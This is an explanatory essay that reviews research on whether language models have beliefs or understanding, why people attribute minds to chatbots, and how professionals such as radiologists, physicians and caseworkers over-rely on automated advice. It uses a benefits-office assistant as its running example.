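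People often talk about gadgets as if they had beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) gives the example of someone who says that her phone thinks it is in the car park. This misleads nobody, because nobody expects the phone to have other thoughts about car parks. He urges more care with language models, which often behave like people but work very differently. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he points out that a simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. He thinks we can use the word "belief" more freely as systems gain ways to check claims against the world. By that standard, the word fits an assistant that can open the call log better than one that has only the pages a clerk uploaded.

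Shevlin's third framework, "minimal cognitive agents", allows that language models may have beliefs and desires in a limited and graded sense. He suggests placing belief-like states on several scales, such as how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other beliefs, and how much emotion they carry. Human beliefs already vary in these ways. Patients with Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't work out what else would have to be true. A language model's "beliefs" cover almost everything people write about, far more than those of a chess computer, which concern only the game, but something the model picks up in one conversation may be gone in the next.

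Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a way to keep the useful part of the intentional stance without deciding what belief is. A system *quasi-believes* something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who believes it. Suppose the assistant leaves March out of its income table, answers "none" when a caseworker asks about March earnings, and drafts a letter to match. It then quasi-believes that the claimant earned nothing in March, whether or not it really believes anything. The attribution is justified as long as it predicts what the assistant will do. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them.

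Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs may be too unstable to be useful. If a user tells a model to play a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once, so he prefers to describe the model as making predictions that depend heavily on context. Chalmers accepts that a model may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is inconsistent, but thinks it is consistent enough on others. Both could be right, and an office would then have to find out on which subjects its assistant is consistent. An inconsistent assistant might answer yes to "Did she report income in March?" but respond to "Why did she hide her March income?" by suggesting reasons she hid it.

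Looking inside a model doesn't yet settle whether it believes something. Millière and Buckner describe four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for an internal state to count as belief-like: it should track the truth, be logically consistent, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model produces. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods for reading such states from a model's internal activity, methods that could pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They were probably detecting something that merely correlates with truth.

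These disagreements have less effect than one might expect on what an office may infer. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends a position about as sceptical as any, yet allows that people can gain knowledge from the outputs. Someone who thinks the assistant has real beliefs must accept that some may be false. Either way, the caseworker needs to know what she can infer from the assistant's past successes about the file in front of her.

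### What one correct answer shows

We often draw large conclusions about people from small samples. If a new colleague correctly explains how the office averages irregular wages over three months, we assume that she can also add up three payslips. This is usually safe, because almost nobody learns the harder skill without the easier one. A language model may have learned its skills in a different order, or learned one without the other.

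*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make this inference about models. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change seemed likely. Wrong answers tended to change people's minds more often than right ones.

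Vafa and colleagues then trained a statistical model to imitate these judgements, and used it to compare people's expectations with the real performance of eight language models. They scored each case like this, before rescaling the totals to run from 0 to 1:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the language model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α sets the penalty for misplaced confidence. The person should use the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99.

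At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4, the most capable model in the study, matched people's expectations best, with a score of 0.569. At 99 per cent it came last, with 0.379, because its successes had led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. The differences at that threshold were small (the best model scored 0.392), and all eight models are now old. The individual failures are perhaps more instructive. Meta's Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked footballers as they swapped positions in one puzzle but not in a nearly identical one.

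Stopping someone's payments is closer to the 99 per cent case. A caseworker who has seen fifty good summaries may have enough evidence to use the assistant to find documents, but not enough to infer that it will catch the one phone call that changes the decision.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work for people and may not work for models. An exam can cover only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A trainee who thinks that gifts count as income will make the same mistake in every file that includes a gift, so a couple of well-chosen questions will reveal the misunderstanding.

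Formally, an *interpretation* of a concept is a function that sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is correct. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation is still wrong. The name comes from the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Under these definitions, exams designed for people are sound tests of a model if the model can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do.

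The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time, but even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed on about 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then stated that they didn't rhyme.

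Mancoridis and colleagues report a scaled error rate of 0.55 for recognising examples. They doubled the raw rate so that 1 would stand for guessing, which means that the models were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical forum post, halves such figures for this reason. It also matters whether people who can define these concepts would do much better. The researchers argue that they would, and support this by showing mistakes that no such person would make, which is weaker evidence than giving people the same tasks. Even in people, a correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding, since students can memorise one. When the researchers also required some correct applications, further success became only modestly more likely.

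### Have newer models closed the gap?

Part of this gap seems to have closed during the study. In a further test, each model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, while o3-mini, a later OpenAI model that works through problems step by step before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

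This consistency didn't extend to every task. In another test, the models wrote new questions on topics where they had already answered correctly, answered them, and marked their own answers. o3-mini made marking errors in about 33 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons step by step, was no better than DeepSeek-V3 at producing examples and was worse at editing them.

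The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and none of it comes from a direct repeat of the study. Millière and Buckner report that leading models can write proofs for competition-level mathematics but may still fail a reworded trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks found in May 2026 that most of the models tested still failed one simple reasoning question. A single question is weak evidence, and a model that passes it next year may have been trained on it. The 40 per cent failure rate may not apply to an assistant that an office buys today, but a model that can prove theorems may still misread a call log.

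People also fail at things they can explain, as Millière and Buckner note. But supervisors have long experience of how caseworkers go wrong, and they design training and checks around it. They have much less experience of how an assistant goes wrong, and the supplier's next update may make some of that experience outdated.

### What "it understands the file" would have to mean

An office can rely on the claim that the assistant understands a file only if staff can use it to predict what the assistant will do with files and questions that nobody has checked. Staff can test this by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could take a file in which the claimant called about her March earnings and delete the record of the call from a copy. The summaries of the two versions should differ on that point. If staff change only her name or the order of the pages, the findings should stay the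 same. If they remove the March bank statement, the summary should report that the statement is missing, not that she had no income. The assistant's answers should also agree when a caseworker asks a neutral question and then a leading one about the same point.

A few such tests can show that the assistant doesn't understand files in this sense, but the office needs many more to show that it does. If staff check 300 files picked at random from those that record an important call, and the assistant mentioned the call every time, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about one such call in a hundred. Whether that is good enough depends on how many people would lose money because of the missed calls, and how easily they could get it back.

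If a summary mentions no calls, a good result would let the caseworker treat that as evidence that there were none. But it wouldn't show that the assistant can distinguish a claimant who forgot to report her earnings from one who hid them.

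## Why do people see a mind behind AI outputs, and does it make them trust the outputs more?

Most people just ask an AI system questions and read the answers, without ever testing it this way. They often get the impression that there is a mind behind the answers. Experiments support the common worry that this impression makes people trust the answers too much, but only for some of the abilities that people attribute to AI systems.

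### Why people see minds in things

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how readily people anthropomorphise. *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people already know about minds, mostly from themselves and other people. They apply this knowledge first when they meet something unfamiliar, and correct it only if they know something better about that thing. *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. It should lead people to see more mind in things that matter to them and behave unpredictably. *Sociality motivation* is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more inclined to see minds in pets and gadgets.

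The benefits caseworker knows a lot about colleagues who summarise files and very little about software that continues text, so she will probably understand the assistant by analogy with a colleague. She also needs to predict what it will do, and thinking of it as a careful reader helps her guess quickly. The wish for company probably matters less for her at work than for someone talking alone to a companion chatbot.

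People need very little prompting to see a mind. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. They also report an evolutionary explanation, that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator did our ancestors little harm, while mistaking a predator for a bush could get them killed. This explanation is plausible but hard to test.

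### Social rules for computers

People also apply social rules to machines that they would say have no mind. Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed this in the 1990s with desktop computers. In one experiment, participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer, yet they rated the computer they had just worked with more favourably when they gave their rating on that computer than when they gave it on another one, much as they might soften their criticism of a person to her face.

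*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this social reaction, which it describes as automatic and unconscious, from anthropomorphism, the intentional attribution of human features. It adds that the social reaction may develop with repeated exposure and depend on how new the technology is, so results from 1990s desktop computers may not apply unchanged to chatbots.

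*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users also consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge have none. They do so most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they type. Staff may therefore say in a survey that an AI assistant has no beliefs but still treat it like a colleague.

### Which features of chatbots prompt this

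For most of history, only people could write a page of apt and original prose. Freire and colleagues point out that Descartes thought using words aptly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. People who infer a mind from fluent text are following a rule that was rarely wrong until a few years ago.

Chatbots give other cues besides fluency. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, examined 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection of chats, along with answers to 100 prompts they designed to draw out human-like behaviour. They identified 17 types of such behaviour, including references to thinking ("I think"), apologies ("I apologize for the confusion") and expressions of sympathy ("I completely understand"). Even the disclaimers use the first person, as in "As an AI language model, I cannot". Karami and colleagues call their coding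 generous, and they didn't measure how readers reacted, so their list doesn't show how strong each cue is. Freire and colleagues add personalisation that resembles memory, since an assistant that refers to last week's question can seem to know the person who asked it.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's emotional expression and apparent reflection on its own thinking had more influence than its apparent knowledge on whether people saw it as conscious. The same cue could make a chatbot seem more conscious to one person and less so to another. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, phrases such as "I might be wrong" and autobiographical references also make chatbots seem more conscious. Even people with technical knowledge can see a chatbot as conscious. In 2022 a Google engineer concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA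 was sentient because it appeared able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness.

A benefits office needs hardly any of these cues. Its assistant could list the documents for March with page numbers and never use the word "I". But the summary would still be fluent, and staff might read it as a colleague's work.

### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has"). According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67 per cent gave it some chance. People who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings, though the survey cannot show whether using it had changed their minds. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*,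 a later survey of 1,736 people in Poland, found that 74 per cent rated it above 1 on the same scale.

Most people seem unwilling to rule out AI consciousness, which is a much weaker view than believing in it. The two-thirds reported in the American survey include anyone who chose 2 out of 100, a rating that looks more like caution than belief. Colombatto's comment in the University of Waterloo's account of the survey, that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality", therefore seems too strong. When Colombatto and Fleming used the same question in a larger study in 2024, 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but half of all participants gave a rating of 6 or lower, and only a minority gave high ratings.

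### Machines, tools and companions

The way other people describe AI also affects how much mind users see in it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The videos were otherwise the same. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

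The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose for cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as getting tired. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions of their own. But people who had seen the tool video reported more trust in the models' outputs, with an average of 4.77 compared with 4.31 for the companion video.

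Nine months later Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 new participants to see whether the videos changed people's behaviour. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, with the help of an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again made people attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it didn't make them agree with Theta more often. Participants agreed with Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the four groups differed by only about two percentage points.

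The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Across all the groups, agreement fell from 85 per cent when an answer was consistent to 62 per cent when it contradicted itself. Among people who had seen the machine video, it fell from 87 to 57 per cent. Perhaps learning how the system worked made them read more critically, though real assistants probably contradict themselves less often than Theta did. The video did not help people reject answers that were consistent but wrong, because they had no way to recognise them.

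### Autonomy and sentience

People who talk about AI often combine autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, with sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. Pauketat and colleagues separated the two in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, who read descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

Calling the AI sentient did more than calling it autonomous to make people see a mind in it, with both thoughts and emotions, and to make them think that AI deserves moral consideration. AI seemed more threatening when the system was called autonomous. People also inferred autonomy from sentience more readily than sentience from autonomy, so a system that seems to have feelings may also seem to make its own decisions.

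The experiments used short written descriptions and didn't test whether anyone would take the AI's advice. They show that "seeing a mind" covers several reactions, and one can increase without the others. A supplier that advertises its product as an independent agent may make claimants more afraid of it without making anyone think it has feelings.

### Do people follow the advice of a system they think is conscious?

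Some evidence suggests that anthropomorphism increases trust. Earlier studies found that people who see more human traits in a robot or chatbot tend to trust it more, and that people trust a self-driving car more if it has a name and a voice. But a name and a voice may make the car seem more competent as well as more human, and it is hard to tell from such experiments which impression produces the trust.

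Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured these impressions separately. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness on the same 100-point scale as before. They also rated it on ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. On average, they rated it 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

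The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The researchers had taken these choices from people who had done the task earlier, so that they could control how accurate the advice was. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy did not improve, because the advice was right 62 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as their first answers.

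Colombatto and colleagues found that people who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious were no more willing to take its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The researchers preregistered a sample of 200 people, but the results were inconclusive, so they registered an extension to a maximum of 500. After exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks, 410 people remained. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the data about fifty times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. It remained unclear whether there was no correlation or a weak negative one.

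People who attributed more intelligence to the AI were clearly more likely to take its advice. An intelligence rating ten points higher went with switching roughly three percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to the AI, such as emotions, were less likely to take its advice, though this link was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect a system with emotions to be volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts. Because people's views about consciousness drew on both experience and intelligence, the two links may have partly cancelled out.

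Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more. Many studies of anthropomorphism and trust measure only how much people say they trust a system, so they could find a link that would disappear if they measured what people did.

This experiment has limits as a guide to office decisions. The advice was only the name of a country, with no fluent explanation, apology or "I think", so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a chatbot whose advice includes these. The task was also factual and low-stakes. Colombatto and colleagues note that attributing emotions to a chatbot might matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. Finally, the study is correlational. Believing that ChatGPT is intelligent may lead people to take its advice, but relying on it may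 also lead people to see it as intelligent.

In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, the companion video raised cognitive ratings but not reliance, which gives some reason to doubt that a general belief in AI's intelligence is enough to make people follow it. The video may have changed those ratings too little to affect behaviour, or people may have judged each answer mainly by how it read. Completing the task lowered the cognitive ratings of people who had seen the video from 5.83 to 5.41, so their impression of the models was partly open to correction.

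People who consider an AI system intelligent tend to follow its advice on matters of fact, but believing that it is conscious doesn't have the same effect on whether they follow it, so the claim that anthropomorphism breeds trust is too broad. Seeing human traits in a system is also only weakly connected with blaming it. Reminding caseworkers that an AI assistant has no feelings would correct a belief that few of them hold strongly and that probably does little to make them rely on it. They are more likely to go wrong by assuming that because the assistant writes well about a file, it has also read it well.

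### Long answers and confident answers

A user who cannot check an answer has to judge it partly by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

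Steyvers and colleagues measured two ways in which such estimates can fail. One is *calibration*, or whether answers that get 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To measure it, they sorted the estimates into bands and added up the errors:

calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

The other is *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a system is right 70 per cent of the time and a person gives every answer 70 per cent confidence, she has good calibration but no discrimination. Her confidence is accurate overall but doesn't help her find the mistakes.

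The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, which measures how well right answers are told from wrong ones, while people reading the usual explanations scored about 0.6. The models' probabilities were also better calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated how often the answers were right. Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers included many on which the models were unsure, and participants used to better results from chatbots would expect too much. That doesn't explain why people's discrimination was so poor.

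In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare answer with a statement of certainty. The extra words didn't help people spot errors, since discrimination was about the same for long explanations (0.54) as for bare answers (0.57). The caseworker might therefore find the claimant's one-page summary more reliable if it ran to two pages, even if nothing on the second page helped her judge the first.

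Statements of certainty also strongly affected people's confidence in answers. Confidence was lowest when an answer began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by dozens of phrases. They did so 4 per cent of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I would say it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the overall range is too wide to be chance.

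People can therefore understand a system's expressions of doubt, but this helps them only if the system expresses doubt about the answers that are less likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little to find a better answer even when they doubted the model's. A caseworker who sees a warning beside the line about March is in a better position, because she can check the call log.

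### "I'm not sure, but..."

People may also respond differently to a hedge depending on whether it is in the first person. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is not strong evidence that first-person hedges work better, because the impersonal ones may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

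If the first person does help, designers face a trade-off. Phrases such as "I might be wrong" seem to make people attribute more consciousness to a chatbot, but first-person hedges also make them rely on it less. An office that removed every "I" from its assistant's output to discourage anthropomorphism might also remove a warning that staff would have noticed. It could replace the hedge with a specific one that doesn't use the first person, such as "no bank statement for March in this file", so that the caseworker knows what to look for. Hedging every line would help little, because the caseworker would doubt the true lines as well as the false ones.

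A system can also lower people's reliance on it by accidentally contradicting itself or by giving them something to check. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, the 308-person study on which Chen and colleagues modelled their follow-up, found that explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

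### People on the receiving end of decisions

The claimant never sees the assistant's wording. If she learns that the office uses AI, she has to judge the whole arrangement from outside, and her judgement may depend on what she compares it with. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a preregistered experiment on this question, with more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. The polling company YouGov recruited them through its online panels.

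The respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once if AI systems made the decision and once if human recruiters did. The researchers randomly varied which question came first. The comparison favoured AI in both orders. Answering the AI question first made people more worried about discrimination by human recruiters, while answering the human question first made them less worried about discrimination by AI.

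Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, suggests that people pay closer attention to the shortcomings of human decision-makers once AI is a possible alternative. The university's account doesn't give the size of the effects, and hiring may differ from benefits, where a claimant already has a payment to lose. The experiment also measured only how biased each kind of recruiter seemed. The recruiters and AI systems were the same whatever the order of the questions, so at least part of what people said about the fairness of each came from the comparison they had just made. A public office that asks claimants whether they would accept AI in its decisions could get a more favourable answer by asking about its caseworkers first.

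## How strongly do professionals and officials defer to automated advice?

Unlike the claimant, her caseworker sees the AI output and has to decide whether to act on it. Researchers have measured how often professionals and officials make this kind of decision wrongly, and their results differ widely. In one experiment, radiologists misread most of the mammograms for which a supposed AI system had suggested the wrong category. In another, more than nine in ten civil servants overruled an algorithm's score. Part of the difference is probably due to how easily each group could see that something was wrong with the advice.

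### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or missing a problem that the system didn't flag, when other available information should have led to a different decision. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), people carried out a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that monitored the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right.

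People with an automated aid made *errors of omission*, missing events that the aid failed to report. They also made *errors of commission*, following the aid's wrong instructions even when the instruments and their own training contradicted those instructions. People who had to watch the instruments without an aid did better at the monitoring task.

In the benefits office, a caseworker makes an error of omission if the summary leaves out the claimant's telephone call and she never opens the call log. She makes an error of commission if she has read the call log but stops the payment anyway because the summary lists the claimant's income as unreported. An office will find errors of omission harder to detect, because nothing in the record shows that she should have checked the log. Most recent experiments give participants an explicit answer to accept or reject, so they measure errors of commission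 and provide little evidence about omission.

### Why people defer

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, summarise two explanations for automation bias from Skitka's group. People tend to assume that automated systems are better than human judgement, and they avoid demanding mental work when they can. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey added a third in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and argued that automation bias comes from how people divide limited attention. For example, a caseworker with many files waiting will look most closely at the things that no automated system is checking.

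The fourth proposed cause is a weaker sense of responsibility. In 2006 Mary Cummings described automation as a "moral buffer", because people feel less answerable for a decision when they think the machine is in charge.

The possible reasons for deference lead to different predictions. If people defer to save effort, they should defer more when checking is laborious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports this pattern. If people defer because they regard machines as authorities, they should follow a machine more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. If they defer because they feel less responsible for the decision, they could follow human advice as well, since a caseworker can also blame a consultant.

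### How to measure deference

The useful way to measure automation bias is to compare people's accuracy when the advice is wrong with their accuracy on the same cases without advice. How often people agree with a system doesn't measure the bias, because if an assistant is right nine times in ten, a caseworker who agrees with it nine times in ten may have checked every file. Counting errors after wrong advice isn't enough either, because people would have got some of those cases wrong anyway.

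Suppose an officer decides whether to stop or continue each of 1,000 payments, and an AI system recommends the right decision for 90 per cent of them. Without advice, the officer is right in 80 per cent of all cases and in 75 per cent of the cases the AI gets wrong. With advice, she is right in 97 per cent of the cases the AI gets right and in 45 per cent of those it gets wrong.

| | Officer right, alone | Officer right, with advice |
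|---|---|---|
| 900 cases the AI gets right | 725 | 873 |
| 100 cases the AI gets wrong | 75 | 45 |
| All 1,000 cases | 800 | 918 |

Her overall accuracy rises from 80 to 91.8 per cent, above the AI's 90 per cent. But on the cases the AI gets wrong, her accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. At least thirty people receive a wrong decision that she would have got right alone.

Her mistakes also overlap more with the AI's. Alone she made 200 errors, 25 of them in cases the AI would have got wrong. With advice she makes 82, and 55 of those, or two thirds, repeat the AI's error. An appeals officer who consults the same system will probably get the same wrong recommendation in those 55 cases.

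The general formula for accuracy with advice is:

accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Here a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, R is the officer's accuracy in those cases, and W is her accuracy in the others. The advice raises her accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a worse system, the advice would still raise her average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 65 per cent of the time. A manager who looked only at the average would then see an improvement and miss the cases in which the advice did harm.

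### Radiologists and a simulated AI product

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment published in 2023 in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicious findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

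Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures for moderately experienced radiologists were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

The study compared mammograms that carried a wrong suggestion with others that carried a right one, rather than with the same mammograms read unaided. Right suggestions may have raised accuracy in the second group, and some of the 12 misleading cases may have been hard. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists therefore overstates the effect of the wrong advice by an unknown amount. Still, it is hard to believe that moderately experienced radiologists would have misread three quarters of those 12 cases unaided.

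A hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong in 12 of every 40 cases. Radiologists using a more accurate product would see fewer bad suggestions but would have more reason to trust each one.

### Physicians and language models

A language model usually explains its answer and sometimes cites sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from CORA and could then change their own. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to write an answer with citations.

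The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted CORA's answer 64 per cent of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own answer 65 per cent of the time when they had been right and CORA was wrong.

The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or one in eight. In those 92, the physicians were right 48 times before they saw CORA's answer and 31 times afterwards, so their accuracy fell from 52 to 34 per cent. In the other 644 decisions, it rose from 73 to 90 per cent. The decisions where CORA was wrong accounted for about a fifth of the physicians' errors before they saw its answer (44 of 215) and nearly half afterwards (61 of 128).

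Chanda and colleagues say that this wasn't automation bias, which they associate with people hardly ever resisting wrong advice. That is a very strict criterion. On the usual definition, a physician who replaces a right answer with a wrong one because a system recommended it has shown the bias, even if she resists the next time.

Citations seem to have affected when the physicians resisted CORA's wrong answers. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When CORA contradicted a physician's right answer and no source seemed to support CORA, the physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support CORA, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also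 have been more plausible in themselves. In the earlier experiment with lay participants, sources made people rely less on wrong answers. Sources may help readers who find that they don't support the answer, but mislead readers who think they do.

Training in AI may not protect physicians from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* set out to test whether AI-trained physicians who are free to ignore the model perform worse after wrong recommendations than after error-free ones. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, reports significant automation bias in a randomised trial of physicians using a language model. Comparing wrong advice with error-free advice will show a larger gap than comparing it with no advice, because it counts the loss of helpful advice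 as well as the harm from wrong advice.

In other trials, physicians made too little use of a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. Access didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. That was an early model, and the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI support did help physicians make better diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The physicians with AI support still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

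### How rare is the harm?

When a trial reports little harm, the comparison also needs care. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a tool, not a language model, that helps pathologists interpret lung tissue. The tool's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate as a result.

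That is 0.2 per cent of all observations, but a tenth of those in which the tool was wrong. A hospital needs the first figure to estimate how many patients the tool will harm by misleading pathologists, and the second to judge how well its pathologists would catch errors if the tool started making more, for example after the laboratory changed its equipment.

In another randomised trial, in real clinics, a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't rule out occasional copying, because a doctor who copied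 one bad assessment in fifty would produce notes much like everyone else's.

### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

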